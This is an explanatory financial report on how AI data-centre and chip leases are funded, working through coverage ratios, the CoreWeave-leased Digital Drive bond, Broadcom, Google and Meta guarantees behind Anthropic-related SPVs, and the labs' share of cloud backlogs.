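Once rent begins, it goes into the controlled accounts described earlier. Under Applied Digital's indenture, three things come out of the rent before any of it counts as surplus: the running costs of the building, the interest and principal on the debt, and any top-up of the reserve. The owner's dividends come from the surplus. Lenders measure how comfortably the rent covers the debt with the debt service coverage ratio:

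**Debt service coverage ratio = (rent − running costs) ÷ (interest + principal due)**

Suppose a building earns $100 million of rent in a year and costs $10 million to run. Its SPV owes $60 million of interest and $15 million of principal. The SPV has $90 million of income after running costs to cover $75 million of debt payments, a ratio of 1.2, so that income could fall by about a sixth before the SPV had to use its reserve. The surplus is $15 million. If the bond has a 50% cash sweep, the SPV must offer to buy back $7.5 million of bonds before it can pay the owner the other $7.5 million.

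Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the owner's income is close to fixed. Clifford Chance reports that rating agencies require a higher coverage ratio when the owner bears these costs. The agencies also dislike service credits, which reduce the rent when the building fails to meet its promised standards of power or cooling. A few months of such failures could lower the ratio even if the tenant is financially healthy.

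A high coverage ratio can be misleading, because the ratio depends on how much principal is due. In April 2026, the rating agency KBRA gave a preliminary BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus that Oracle is renting (KBRA, 2026). Their average coverage ratio was only 1.13, but Oracle has agreed to pay all the usual property costs, its parent company guarantees the rent, and repayment does not depend on Oracle renewing its leases. A bond that requires no principal until its last day can have a ratio of 2 and still be much riskier than these notes.

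### Bullet and amortising bonds

A bullet bond repays all of its principal on the final day, while an amortising bond repays it in instalments, as most home mortgages do. Ordinary junk bonds are nearly always bullets, but some data-centre developers have offered instalments to attract buyers. Core Scientific agreed to repay 11.5% of its original debt each year, and Edged Compute, another developer, agreed to 4.5%, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

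These instalments reduce the final payment but don't eliminate it. Even if Core Scientific had begun paying them immediately, five years of instalments would have repaid 57.5% of the bond, leaving about $1.4 billion. They actually start later, and the SPV may defer them if a data-centre lease ends. Deferral makes an immediate default less likely, but the debt then stops shrinking just when lenders would most like to get their money back.

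Core Scientific can repay its debt quickly, which may be partly because it borrowed relatively little for its capacity. Its bond comes to about $5.6 million per megawatt, based on the 590 megawatts reported in the newsletter on Sina, compared with $14.5 million for the Digital Drive bond discussed below. In April, Mike Best, a portfolio manager at Barings, told Bloomberg that the early deals might be safer than later ones because the best borrowers in a growing sector tend to borrow first.

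A developer has good reasons to prefer a bullet, because the yearly payments are lower and the developer may be able to refinance on better terms once the building is finished and a tenant is paying. Core Scientific can repay its bond early at any time, but before May 2028 it would normally have to compensate investors for lost interest. After that, it can repay at prices set in advance. The company can therefore refinance at a lower rate if interest rates fall, or keep its existing rate if they rise, though only until 2031.

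The drawback of a five-year bullet bond on a fifteen-year lease is that repayment depends both on the tenant paying rent for five years and on someone then lending enough to repay the principal. That lender will look at the remaining ten years of rent, the tenant's finances at the time, and what other investments pay. The SPV could therefore default even if its tenant had never missed a payment.

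The interest rates lenders demand can change quickly. The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%* reports that the rate for Applied Digital's North Dakota campus fell by that amount within six months. A few months later, in October, one of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The two are not directly comparable, because the campus bond is secured by a building. But a developer whose debt fell due in October would have faced a very different market than in June.

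A long lease reduces this risk. Clifford Chance recommends that the tenant be committed until well after the final debt payment is due, so that a new lender can lend against rent that is already under contract. Rating agencies give little or no weight to renewals that the tenant can refuse.

### The Digital Drive bond

Digital Drive is a data-centre campus near Richmond, Virginia. In September 2026 its developers, Cedarwood Investment Group, PowerHouse Data Centers and an affiliate of Blue Owl, sold $1.1 billion of five-year notes to pay for more capacity there. CoreWeave has agreed to rent all 76 megawatts for 15 years, for $2.94 billion in total. S&P rated the notes BB-, three steps below investment grade, and named reliance on a single junk-rated tenant as a key risk, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

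The notes pay a coupon of 8.875%, or about $98 million a year in interest. Investors bought them at 98.5% of face value, which raised the yield to 9.25%. If the rent is the same every year, it comes to $196 million a year before running costs, twice the interest.

That average may overstate the rent in the early years, because many leases raise the rent by a fixed percentage each year. If CoreWeave's rent rises by 3% a year, the first year's rent would be about $158 million, or 1.6 times the interest. The examples below assume level rent and no running costs, and both assumptions make the bondholder's position look stronger.

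Morgan Stanley's tracker gives March 2028 as the delivery date. Interest over the 18 months before then will total about $146 million. If this comes out of the bond's proceeds, about $937 million is left for the building, before fees. After delivery, the tenant pays rent for three and a half years before the notes mature in September 2031.

Press accounts of the sale do not mention instalments. The next table compares a bullet, where all the principal is repaid at maturity, with the two repayment schedules that other developers agreed to in April. It assumes that instalments start when the rent does and fall due twice a year.

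| | Bullet | 4.5% a year | 11.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and principal in the first year of rent | $98 million | $146 million | $221 million |
| Coverage ratio, before running costs | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Still owed in September 2031 | $1.1 billion | $927 million | $657 million |

Digital Drive couldn't afford the fastest repayment schedule from its rent. Even if all its rent went to the bondholders, they would still be owed about $706 million at maturity. Repaying the debt this way would take nearly eight years of rent, and the bond allows less than half of that.

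The lease is long enough for a new loan, because in September 2031 CoreWeave would still owe eleven and a half years of rent, worth about $2.25 billion. Whether that rent is enough to support a loan of $1.1 billion depends on the interest rate. The table shows what the owner would have to pay each year to clear the new loan by the end of the lease.

| Interest rate in 2031 | Yearly payment | Share of the rent |
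|---|---|---|
| 7% | $141 million | 72% |
| 9.25% | $157 million | 80% |
| 12% | $179 million | 91% |
| 15% | $204 million | 104% |

At 7%, this is a fairly ordinary loan. At 12%, the rent leaves hardly anything for running costs or a bad year, and at 15% it can't repay the loan. The owner could instead sell another bullet bond, which would lower the yearly payment, but the same problem would return when that bond came due, with fewer years left on the lease. The owner could also put in more of its own money.

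If the rent starts a year late, the SPV has to find another $98 million for interest. It also loses a year of income before the notes mature, so its total surplus over interest falls from about $344 million to $148 million. The damage may be temporary if the fifteen years run from the start of rent, because CoreWeave would still owe the full $2.94 billion and a lender in 2031 would see twelve and a half years of rent ahead. The SPV would then only have to cover the gap from its reserve or the developers' money. A delay long enough to let CoreWeave end the lease would be far worse.

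If CoreWeave stops paying after two years, in March 2030, the SPV will have earned about $197 million more than its interest. If the bond has a 50% cash sweep, half of that surplus might have gone towards reducing the debt to about $1 billion, and the other half to the owners. Without a sweep, the owners might have taken all of it. A reserve holding six months of interest would cover the September 2030 payment, but the SPV would default the following March unless it had found a new tenant. Under the usual terms, bondholders could then demand immediate repayment and take the site.

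How much they recovered would depend on the new rent. CoreWeave's rent works out at about $215 a month per kilowatt of capacity. CREFC, a trade association for property lenders, gives a typical range of $100 to $150 for large buildings with a single tenant on a lease of 10 to 15 years. At those rents, Digital Drive would earn $91 million to $137 million a year. It needs about $107 a month per kilowatt just to cover interest on the full debt.

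So the bond could survive the loss of CoreWeave if a new tenant arrived quickly and paid a normal rent, though it would be hard to refinance. Rents for buildings designed for AI may be well above CREFC's general range, which would make the bond safer. But if CoreWeave failed because demand for compute had collapsed, the owner might have few tenants to choose from, and they would know the owner was desperate.

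### Does anyone else have a claim on the same building?

When two debts rank equally, their holders share the collateral in proportion to what each is owed. No published account of the Digital Drive sale identifies another debt that ranks alongside the notes. Two earlier financings involve some of the same companies:

- Milbank (2024), a law firm, advised lenders on $600 million for a Virginia site that Blue Owl, PowerHouse and the developer Chirisa were building for CoreWeave.
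- IREI's *Blue Owl, Chirisa Technology Parks and PowerHouse Data Centers announce next phase* describes a $750 million transaction in the same partnership, whose construction at Chirisa's campus in Chesterfield, Virginia, began with 120 megawatts.

Neither announcement mentions Digital Drive, and Chirisa is not among the developers behind the September notes. These are probably separate debts on separate buildings.

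Applied Digital's indenture allows its SPV to borrow more later for additional projects, and the new lenders may rank equally with the existing bondholders. The new project must have a lease with a tenant that meets set criteria, and at least two rating agencies must confirm that the SPV's rating will not fall. Total debt may not exceed 74% of the projects' cost.

These conditions are fairly protective, but they apply when the SPV borrows, and the new project can go wrong afterwards. Suppose an SPV with $1.1 billion of bonds borrows another $500 million for a second building. The tenants leave before it is finished, and a buyer pays $1.1 billion for the first building and $100 million for the second. The lenders share $1.2 billion against debts of $1.6 billion, so each gets 75 cents on the dollar. Without the second project, the original bondholders would have been repaid in full. If Digital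 Drive's terms resemble Applied Digital's, its investors have to consider the risk from future buildings that haven't been proposed yet.

### Who pays if the building or its power is late?

A data-centre landlord usually supplies a "powered shell", which Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* defines as a structure with power for the tenant's own servers. The shell and the power may be ready at different times. A developer can hire more builders to finish the shell sooner, but can do much less to speed up a utility that has to build a substation or a power line. The lease determines who loses money during the wait.

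In October 2025, Morgan Stanley listed the protections that investors should want in data-centre bonds. The first was rent that begins when the developer delivers the shell, whether or not power is available. A year later, only one of the 20 junk-rated bonds in Morgan Stanley's tracker had this protection, according to 新浪网, which does not name the bond. The tracker appeared in an early November 2026 report whose title translates roughly as "The State of AI Financing: Pause, Not Retreat".

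The protection is rare because tenants accept it only if they badly need the space or get something in return, such as a lower rent. If the data centre had no power, CoreWeave would have to pay rent on it while earning nothing from its own customers there.

Some of the other 19 bonds have large reserves or completion guarantees to protect investors, and a lease can also fix the date when rent begins. Oracle's Michigan leases do this, so Oracle bears the cost if the builders are late. Rallies' *Data-Center Developer Sells $999M 9% Junk Bonds for 50MW SoftBank-Leased Facility* describes a similar arrangement in Austin, Texas, where payments begin in December even if construction is unfinished. But fixed dates are also uncommon. Barclays analysts found them in four of 27 data-centre bonds, including investment-grade ones, and only one of the four was a junk bond. They also found that only two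 of the 27 had fully operating buildings.

For most of these bonds, the SPV therefore receives no rent during a delay but still owes interest. Each quarter without rent costs Digital Drive about $24 million in interest. The newsletter puts the quarterly cost at about $87 million for Galaxy's Texas campus, also built for CoreWeave, and $130 million for two bonds that finance buildings for Nvidia in Nevada. Nvidia can easily afford its rent, but that does not help bondholders until the rent is due.

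The lease also determines whether the tenant can leave if the building is late or unreliable. Clifford Chance advises developers to let a tenant leave only after serious, uncorrected failures by the landlord or a long interruption outside anyone's control, and then only from the affected part of the site. It also advises charging the departing tenant a fee large enough to cover the debt. Applied Digital's indenture requires its SPV to use such a fee to redeem bonds, but a bankrupt tenant may not be able to pay one.

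Even after the building opens, a utility may cut its power when the grid is short of electricity, or take back capacity that the tenant has been slow to use. Under the lease terms that Clifford Chance considers acceptable to lenders, the tenant then gets a limited rent reduction but cannot end the lease. It is safer still for lenders if the tenant pays the full rent first. The SPV pays its debt, then refunds the tenant from any money left over before paying dividends to the owner. This shifts the cost of a power cut from the bondholders to the tenant and the owner.

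These are a law firm's recommendations to developers, and a tenant with a choice of sites can refuse them. Construction and power contracts also leave room for argument over who caused a delay. *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, predicts such disputes because developers have promised to build so quickly. Even an SPV that eventually won its case might go without the rent while a court decided.

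A developer can reduce some of these risks before it borrows. Two recent investment-grade projects, River Bend in Louisiana and Beacon Point in Texas, have construction contracts with a guaranteed maximum price, which makes the contractor responsible for most cost overruns. Both projects' bonds amortise fully, so they leave nothing to refinance. River Bend nevertheless received only the lowest investment-grade rating. Clifford Chance include both projects among those whose ratings were held down by structural risks such as construction, even though a hyperscaler rents the space or guarantees the rent.

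Politics has become another source of delay. Democrats won several governorships in November 2026 after campaigning for tighter rules on data centres, and Goldman Sachs estimated that state-level pauses could affect about 45% of planned US capacity. The investment bank Jefferies reported that a bill to pause construction in Virginia was already advancing before the legislature's January session. The proposal in Texas would exempt projects already under construction. If Virginia did the same, Digital Drive could continue, although new rules on power connections or taxes might still raise its costs.

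Digital Drive's notes fell from about 98 cents on the dollar in late September to 92.1 cents in early November. At that price, a buyer who holds the notes to maturity would earn about 11% a year if the SPV pays in full. CoreWeave's own bonds had also fallen, so construction explains only part of the drop. But the newsletter found that bonds for buildings with later completion dates generally traded at deeper discounts, including one for a building in Oklahoma, where the governorship had not changed parties.

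## What do investment-grade guarantors promise, and what do they leave out?

An investment-grade guarantor usually promises to cover part of a debt after a specific event, such as a tenant's failure to pay rent. It rarely promises that the building will open or that anyone will refinance the bonds, and it often leaves out the lenders who take the most risk. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt behind Anthropic's first large set of leased chips, but not the other $4.5 billion. Google supports the rent at five data centres that Anthropic will use, but at Lake Mariner, in New York State, its support starts only when the lease begins. Meta guarantees the value of a Louisiana campus where it is the tenant and can leave after four years.

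### Why would a supplier lend its credit?

A supplier with a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic can reduce the high interest lenders would otherwise charge by agreeing to absorb some of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls this vendor-supported financing. The supplier doesn't have to provide cash at the start, because outside investors lend the money.

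In return, the supplier sells more. Broadcom designs custom AI chips and has worked with Google on several generations of its tensor processing units (TPUs). It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the year after, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Anthropic is likely to be its largest compute customer in 2027. In June, Broadcom (2026) presented the first Anthropic deal, for a little over one gigawatt, as the start of a programme of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, meant to serve labs including OpenAI.

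A profitable supplier can also afford to guarantee debt that a bank would not. In the quarter to May 2026, Broadcom made $9.3 billion of operating income on $15.0 billion of semiconductor sales, or 62 cents per dollar, before stock pay and some other costs. Suppose a supplier spends $50 to provide equipment, sells it for $100, and guarantees $85 of the debt that paid for it. If the customer defaults at once and the equipment resells for $40, the supplier pays the lenders the remaining $45 and still makes $5 overall. A bank that gave the same guarantee for a $1 fee would lose $44.

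Broadcom's margin on complete racks may be much thinner, because racks contain other companies' parts. But any profit on the sale offsets some of the guarantee's cost. A supplier's guarantee is therefore weaker evidence that the lab is creditworthy than a bank's would be.

Google has more ways to gain. The sites will run its chips, and it owns roughly 14% of Anthropic. It also received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, for supporting the leases at Lake Mariner. If the project does well, those rights become valuable and Google never has to pay on its guarantee. If Google uses them, TeraWulf's other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company.

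### Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chips

The SPV in the first deal, AI XPV Platform, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, add about $800 million of equity, a figure that comes from press reports. The debt has three tranches, or layers, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment:

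| Layer | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expect the SPV to have drawn around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Unlike the buyers of most data-centre bonds, these lenders therefore always have some equipment they could seize against the money they have advanced.

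Broadcom has to pay if its customer defaults on the lease. Its quarterly report describes a backstop for the customer's lease obligations over five-year terms. Broadcom didn't name the customer in the report, but did in an announcement the next day.

The report puts Broadcom's maximum exposure at $29 billion, which is $1 billion less than the two senior tranches combined. The exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. The difference may arise because Anthropic will have started paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive. If so, the outstanding senior debt might never exceed $29 billion.

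The $29 billion is also a gross figure. As Cape Fear Advisors explain, accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could pay, before any recoveries. Broadcom would recover something, because after a default it can sell the racks or take over the lease. But no filing estimates what used racks would sell for, so outsiders can't calculate Broadcom's likely loss.

The B lenders and the shareholders get nothing directly from Broadcom. They could still benefit if Broadcom took over the lease, kept the chips running for another customer and paid the full rent, some of which goes towards the B tranche. If Broadcom sold the racks instead, the B lenders would receive only what was left after the senior lenders were repaid. Broadcom would presumably choose whichever option cost it less.

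### What would each lender get back if Anthropic defaulted?

The outcome depends on how much debt remains and what the chips are worth. The example below assumes that Broadcom sells the racks, that A1 and A2 rank equally, and that the sale costs nothing. It also assumes that Broadcom's cap applies to what the senior lenders are still owed after the sale. The racks originally cost $35.3 billion, the sum of the debt and the equity.

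In the early default, the SPV has drawn all the debt and repaid none, which is slightly harsher than the real schedule allows. In the later default, Anthropic has paid rent for three years. If the SPV repays its senior debt in equal yearly payments at 5.75% interest, by then it owes $13 billion of the original $30 billion. The B tranche has received interest but no principal.

| Default | Racks sell for | A1 receives | A2 receives | B receives | Broadcom pays |
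|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $33 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Early | $18 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
| Early | $0.5 billion | $5.9 billion | $23.6 billion | Nothing | $29 billion |
| After three years | $16 billion | $2.6 billion | $10.4 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| After three years | $7 billion | $2.6 billion | $10.4 billion | Nothing | $6 billion |

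The senior lenders are very safe as long as Broadcom can pay. In the example, they lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion in an early default, and they would lose about 3% even if the racks were worthless.

The B lenders have much less protection. In an early default, they lose everything if the racks have lost 15% of their value, and second-hand equipment can easily lose that much. In a default three years later, they recover some of their money if the racks have kept more than 37% of their original value, and all of it if the racks have kept half. The B tranche therefore becomes safer with time only if the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value.

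The 57% fall in the spot rent of Nvidia's H100, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how fast that could be. If the racks lost the same share of their value in two years, they would be worth about $15 billion, while the SPV would still owe its senior lenders about $19 billion. Broadcom would pay nearly $4 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing.

The comparison isn't exact, because rents and resale prices can move differently. In a shortage like the one in 2026, used chips might sell for much more. But TPUs probably have fewer possible buyers than Nvidia's chips, and Broadcom would be selling more than a gigawatt of them, possibly because demand for AI had fallen.

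### Broadcom's larger deal in October

Broadcom gave similar support to a second SPV in October 2026, but it covers a smaller share of the money. Lenders are providing $63 billion for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease, with deliveries due to start in 2027. According to the joint statement by Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026), the debt consists of a first lien, which has the first claim on the equipment, and a second lien, which ranks behind it. Broadcom's support equals the amount of the first lien.

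KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, another Reuters story, puts the first lien at about $43.5 billion. The remaining $19.5 billion, or 31% of the debt, lacks Broadcom's support, compared with 13% in the first deal. Only Blackstone has committed money to the second lien.

Investors might have accepted this because they had become more confident in Anthropic, whose revenue had grown quickly since the spring. Broadcom might also have wanted to limit its risk, which the thicker junior layer does. If the racks cost $63 billion and Anthropic defaulted early, the racks could lose 31% of their value before Broadcom had to pay anything.

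The new support may also work differently from the June backstop. Broadcom described the backstop as covering lease obligations, whereas the banks call the new support "residual value support" for the SPV, which suggests that it depends on the equipment's value. The statement does not specify what would trigger the support or how long it would last.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through the convertible notes described earlier, or to find another lender. The notes could pay for about a third of a five-year TPU lease costing $125.2 billion. They help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash, but they don't protect lenders as a guarantee would, because the money is least likely to be available after a default, when a guarantee would pay. According to KSL, Anthropic warned that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its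 ability to use the notes to pay it.

If Anthropic uses money borrowed from Broadcom to pay rent on chips whose debt Broadcom supports, each dollar reduces the guarantee but increases the loan, so Broadcom would have the same amount at risk. Broadcom has some collateral of its own, because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. Anthropic's other creditors probably could not count on that cash.

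### Google's support for Fluidstack's rent

Anthropic's first racks from AI XPV Platform are going into data centres run by Fluidstack. Five SPVs have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build these sites. Fluidstack will rent them, with Google's support, and supply the capacity to Anthropic. The amounts below come from Epoch AI, and the last column is the debt divided by the capacity.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
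|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

River Bend and Meridian owe much more per megawatt than the other three. That doesn't necessarily make them riskier, since the buildings may have cost more or the developers may have put in less of their own money. But if Google had to either pay off a site's debt or take over its lease, paying off the debt would cost far more per megawatt at these two.

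The terms differ between sites. Lake Mariner's are the clearest, and they divide the risks between three companies:

- TeraWulf has to finish the buildings.
- Fluidstack has to pay rent on each building once TeraWulf delivers it. The lease lasts ten years, and Fluidstack has two options to extend it by five years.
- Google has to step in if Fluidstack defaults. It can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

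TeraWulf announced in August 2025 that Google's support would total about $3.2 billion, the same as the debt. Google's support for each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so it doesn't guarantee the whole bond. Before a lease begins, bondholders rely on TeraWulf to finish the building and on the reserve to pay interest.

This matters most if TeraWulf finishes only part of the campus. Suppose it delivers 189 megawatts, half the planned capacity, and then runs out of money. The SPV would still owe $3.2 billion and about $248 million of interest a year, but it would receive only half the expected rent. The debt per working megawatt would be $16.9 million, twice what was planned. Google would support only the rent on the finished half and owe nothing for the unfinished buildings, because nobody has started renting them.

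The gap closes as the buildings open, so a bondholder who buys after Lake Mariner is complete has a much safer investment than one who bought at the start, even though the borrower, tenant and guarantor are the same.

Google's obligation also starts when Fluidstack defaults, not when Anthropic does. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe rent to TeraWulf's SPV and might pay it for a while from its own cash or by finding another customer. A young company that had lost the customer for five sites would probably miss payments soon, but lenders could still face a delay.

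The support doesn't remove the refinancing risk described in the previous section either. TeraWulf's notes are due in 2030, well before the ten-year lease ends, and a failure to refinance them would not trigger Google's support.

Lake Mariner's debt carries a 7.75% interest rate, well above what investment-grade companies were paying, which suggests that investors noticed these limits. Epoch AI attribute the high rate partly to possible construction delays and to the conditions on Google's support. Lake Mariner has no similar debt without that support, so nobody can calculate how much interest Google's promise saved.

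If Anthropic failed, Google and Broadcom might need each other's cooperation, because the SPV that owns the racks does not own the buildings that house them. Broadcom would need somewhere to run the chips if it took over their lease, and Google would need equipment to run in the building if it took that over. Leaving the racks in place for a new customer would suit both companies. But if Google wanted the space for other equipment, Broadcom might have to move the racks or sell them at a lower price. The lenders to each SPV have no direct control over the other guarantor's decisions.

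### Anthropic's direct leases in Kentucky and Texas

Anthropic has also started to lease buildings without going through Fluidstack. In July 2026, TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors says delivery will run from late 2027 to early 2028. The lease is worth about $19 billion, or an average of $950 million a year.

TeraWulf says in its filing that the payments are "expected to be supported by an investment-grade credit", but it doesn't name the company. Google is an obvious candidate, since it supports TeraWulf's leases at Lake Mariner. "Expected" is also weaker than a lender would want. Without the signed terms, a lender can't tell whether the support would cover all 20 years of rent or only a fixed amount, or whether it would start before the building opened.

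Google's role in Texas is better documented, though still through press reports. Forkast, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility for a site that a group led by Nexus Data Centers is developing for Anthropic. Google is guaranteeing billions of dollars of lease and power-purchase commitments. The power guarantee goes beyond the support at Lake Mariner because it also protects companies that sell electricity to the site, which want an assured buyer for many years even if Anthropic leaves.

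A direct lease removes the risk that Fluidstack fails while Anthropic is healthy. It also makes Anthropic's own default the likely trigger for the guarantee, because there is no company in between that might keep paying for a few months.

### Meta's guarantee at Hyperion

At Hyperion, the Louisiana campus that Beignet's bonds are paying for, the guarantee has a different purpose because Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. Meta announced in October 2025 that its leases would have an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Rent is due to start in 2029, and the bonds mature in 2049. Without a promise beyond the leases, lenders could have counted on only four years of rent to support twenty years of payments.

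Meta's residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or chooses not to renew it, and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on what the campus is worth at that time. Leaving is therefore expensive for Meta when data centres have lost value, but costs it little if another tenant would readily take the campus.

The guarantee's length fits the debt fairly well. If each renewal also lasts four years, Meta's last decision about whether to stay comes at the end of the sixteenth year. If it stays, it pays rent until the bonds mature.

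Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when Beignet owes $20 billion and the guarantee covers the same amount. If the campus is worth $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion. Beignet then has to raise the other $14 billion by selling the campus or finding a new tenant. If the $14 billion value came from an appraisal and the best buyer offers only $11 billion, lenders could be $3 billion short even though Meta has paid everything it owed. Lenders would also lose money if the value fell by more than Meta's cap.

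A long lease would have been simpler, but the short one lets Meta leave if it no longer needs the campus. US accounting rules also generally require a tenant to record rent only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. A residual value guarantee adds to the recorded liability only to the extent that the tenant will probably have to pay. Meta can therefore give lenders much of the security of a long lease while reporting a smaller liability.

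Hyperion's bondholders depend on Meta for both the rent and the guarantee. Meta's advertising business can pay the rent, so they don't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI. But if Meta failed, they would lose both protections, whereas at Lake Mariner Google is left to pay if Fluidstack fails. S&P did not consider a failure by Meta a serious danger and rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself.

### What remains uncovered

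A guarantee also depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. If Broadcom could not pay, the senior lenders would still have the racks, but they would have to claim any shortfall from Broadcom alongside its other creditors. Moody's calls Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warns that Broadcom's risk would increase if it supported several such deals in a short time. Broadcom's two promises for Anthropic's chips already total up to $72.5 billion, although they may not reach their maximum amounts at the same time.

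The table lists the main gaps and the people who would bear the loss.

| What is not covered | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Google's support at Lake Mariner does not apply to a building until its lease begins | TeraWulf first, then the noteholders |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion in Broadcom's first deal and about $19.5 billion in its second | The B lenders; Blackstone and any other second-lien lenders |
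| Sums above the cap | Broadcom's $29 billion is less than the $30 billion of senior commitments, and Meta's payment also has a limit | Senior lenders, if the racks or the campus are worth very little |
| Refinancing | Fluidstack pays its rent, but nobody will replace Lake Mariner's notes in 2030 | The noteholders, and TeraWulf if they take the site |
| The guarantor's own default | Broadcom or Google cannot pay, or Meta stops paying both its rent and its guarantee | All the lenders it supported, who keep their collateral and a claim on the guarantor |

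## How far do the cloud companies and guarantors themselves depend on the labs?

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could lose both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and still pay the rent and guarantees they owe. Their growth plans would suffer badly, but advertising, retail, software and ordinary cloud customers bring in much more revenue than the labs. Broadcom could probably pay too, although if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would also lose what is likely to be its largest compute customer. Oracle is harder to judge, because one contract with OpenAI makes up nearly half of its contracted future sales. CoreWeave has no older business to fall back on, so it depends on revenue from AI customers of some kind.

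### How much of the backlog comes from the labs?

A company's backlog is the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. The Information, quoted by Parekh in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, found that contracts involving OpenAI and Anthropic were worth more than half of the $2 trillion backlog at the major cloud providers.

The table compares the face value of the labs' contracts with each supplier's backlog. The contract values come from AIStockWire and Anthropic's filing. Microsoft's backlog comes from Evans (2026), *Hyperscaler Backlog Hits $2 Trillion!*, Oracle's from Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's from Sean, and Alphabet's from Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

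| Supplier | Backlog | Contracts with the two labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $627 billion (May) | $295 billion | 47% |
| Oracle | $664 billion (August) | About $300 billion, all from OpenAI | 45% |
| Amazon | $578 billion (September) | $248 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | $568 billion (September) | At least $121 billion, from Anthropic | At least 21% |

These shares are approximate because a contract's face value includes capacity that the supplier has already delivered, which is no longer in the backlog, and because the dates don't quite match. Alphabet's share is the least certain. The Information reported that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google over five years, which would have been 43% of Google Cloud's backlog in May. Anthropic's filing shows a much smaller minimum over a longer period, and Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same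 agreements.

The labs make up 43% of the backlog but a smaller share of today's income, because they sign for many years ahead while many other customers buy as they go. Amazon's contract with Anthropic is worth an average of $11 billion a year, and OpenAI's $138 billion contract would add about $17 billion a year if it runs for eight years. Together they would equal 15% of the present revenue of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and less than 4% of Amazon's total revenue.

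Evans argues more broadly in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (2026) that people who worry about a bubble ignore how broad and diverse the hyperscalers' customer base is. That is a good answer to the fear that Amazon or Microsoft would go bankrupt without the labs. It is less convincing about the companies' investment plans, because they are building for the backlog as well as for today's customers. If a lab failed, its cloud supplier would lose the future revenue but still owe much of the money for the buildings and chips it had ordered.

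### Could the hyperscalers pay without the labs?

**Meta** depends on the labs least, because it buys compute mainly for its own products. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion of contracts in which Meta is the customer. If OpenAI and Anthropic both closed, Meta's advertisers would have little reason to leave, and Meta might be able to rent compute for less. Its main cost would come from its guarantee at Hyperion, because a glut of data centres would make it more expensive for Meta to leave the campus.

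**Microsoft** has the largest share of its backlog from the labs, but it was the only one of the five big borrowers to sell no bonds in 2026. Part of its exposure comes from its contracts to buy compute from other companies, which total $70.9 billion by AIStockWire's count. Nscale, a British neocloud, values its agreements with Microsoft at up to $43.8 billion. Microsoft would have to keep paying for whatever these suppliers delivered, even if it had wanted the capacity for OpenAI, which protects the neoclouds' lenders at Microsoft's expense.

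For now, Microsoft's problem is too little capacity. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents were arriving late. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, so Microsoft could lose part of its contract with the lab if a neocloud is late.

Alphabet has given the most guarantees. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's signed backstops for other companies' data-centre leases rose from $16.9 billion to $48.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet has also promised another $27.7 billion of backstops and guaranteed $22.8 billion of payments, mainly for power equipment, which brings the total to $98.5 billion.

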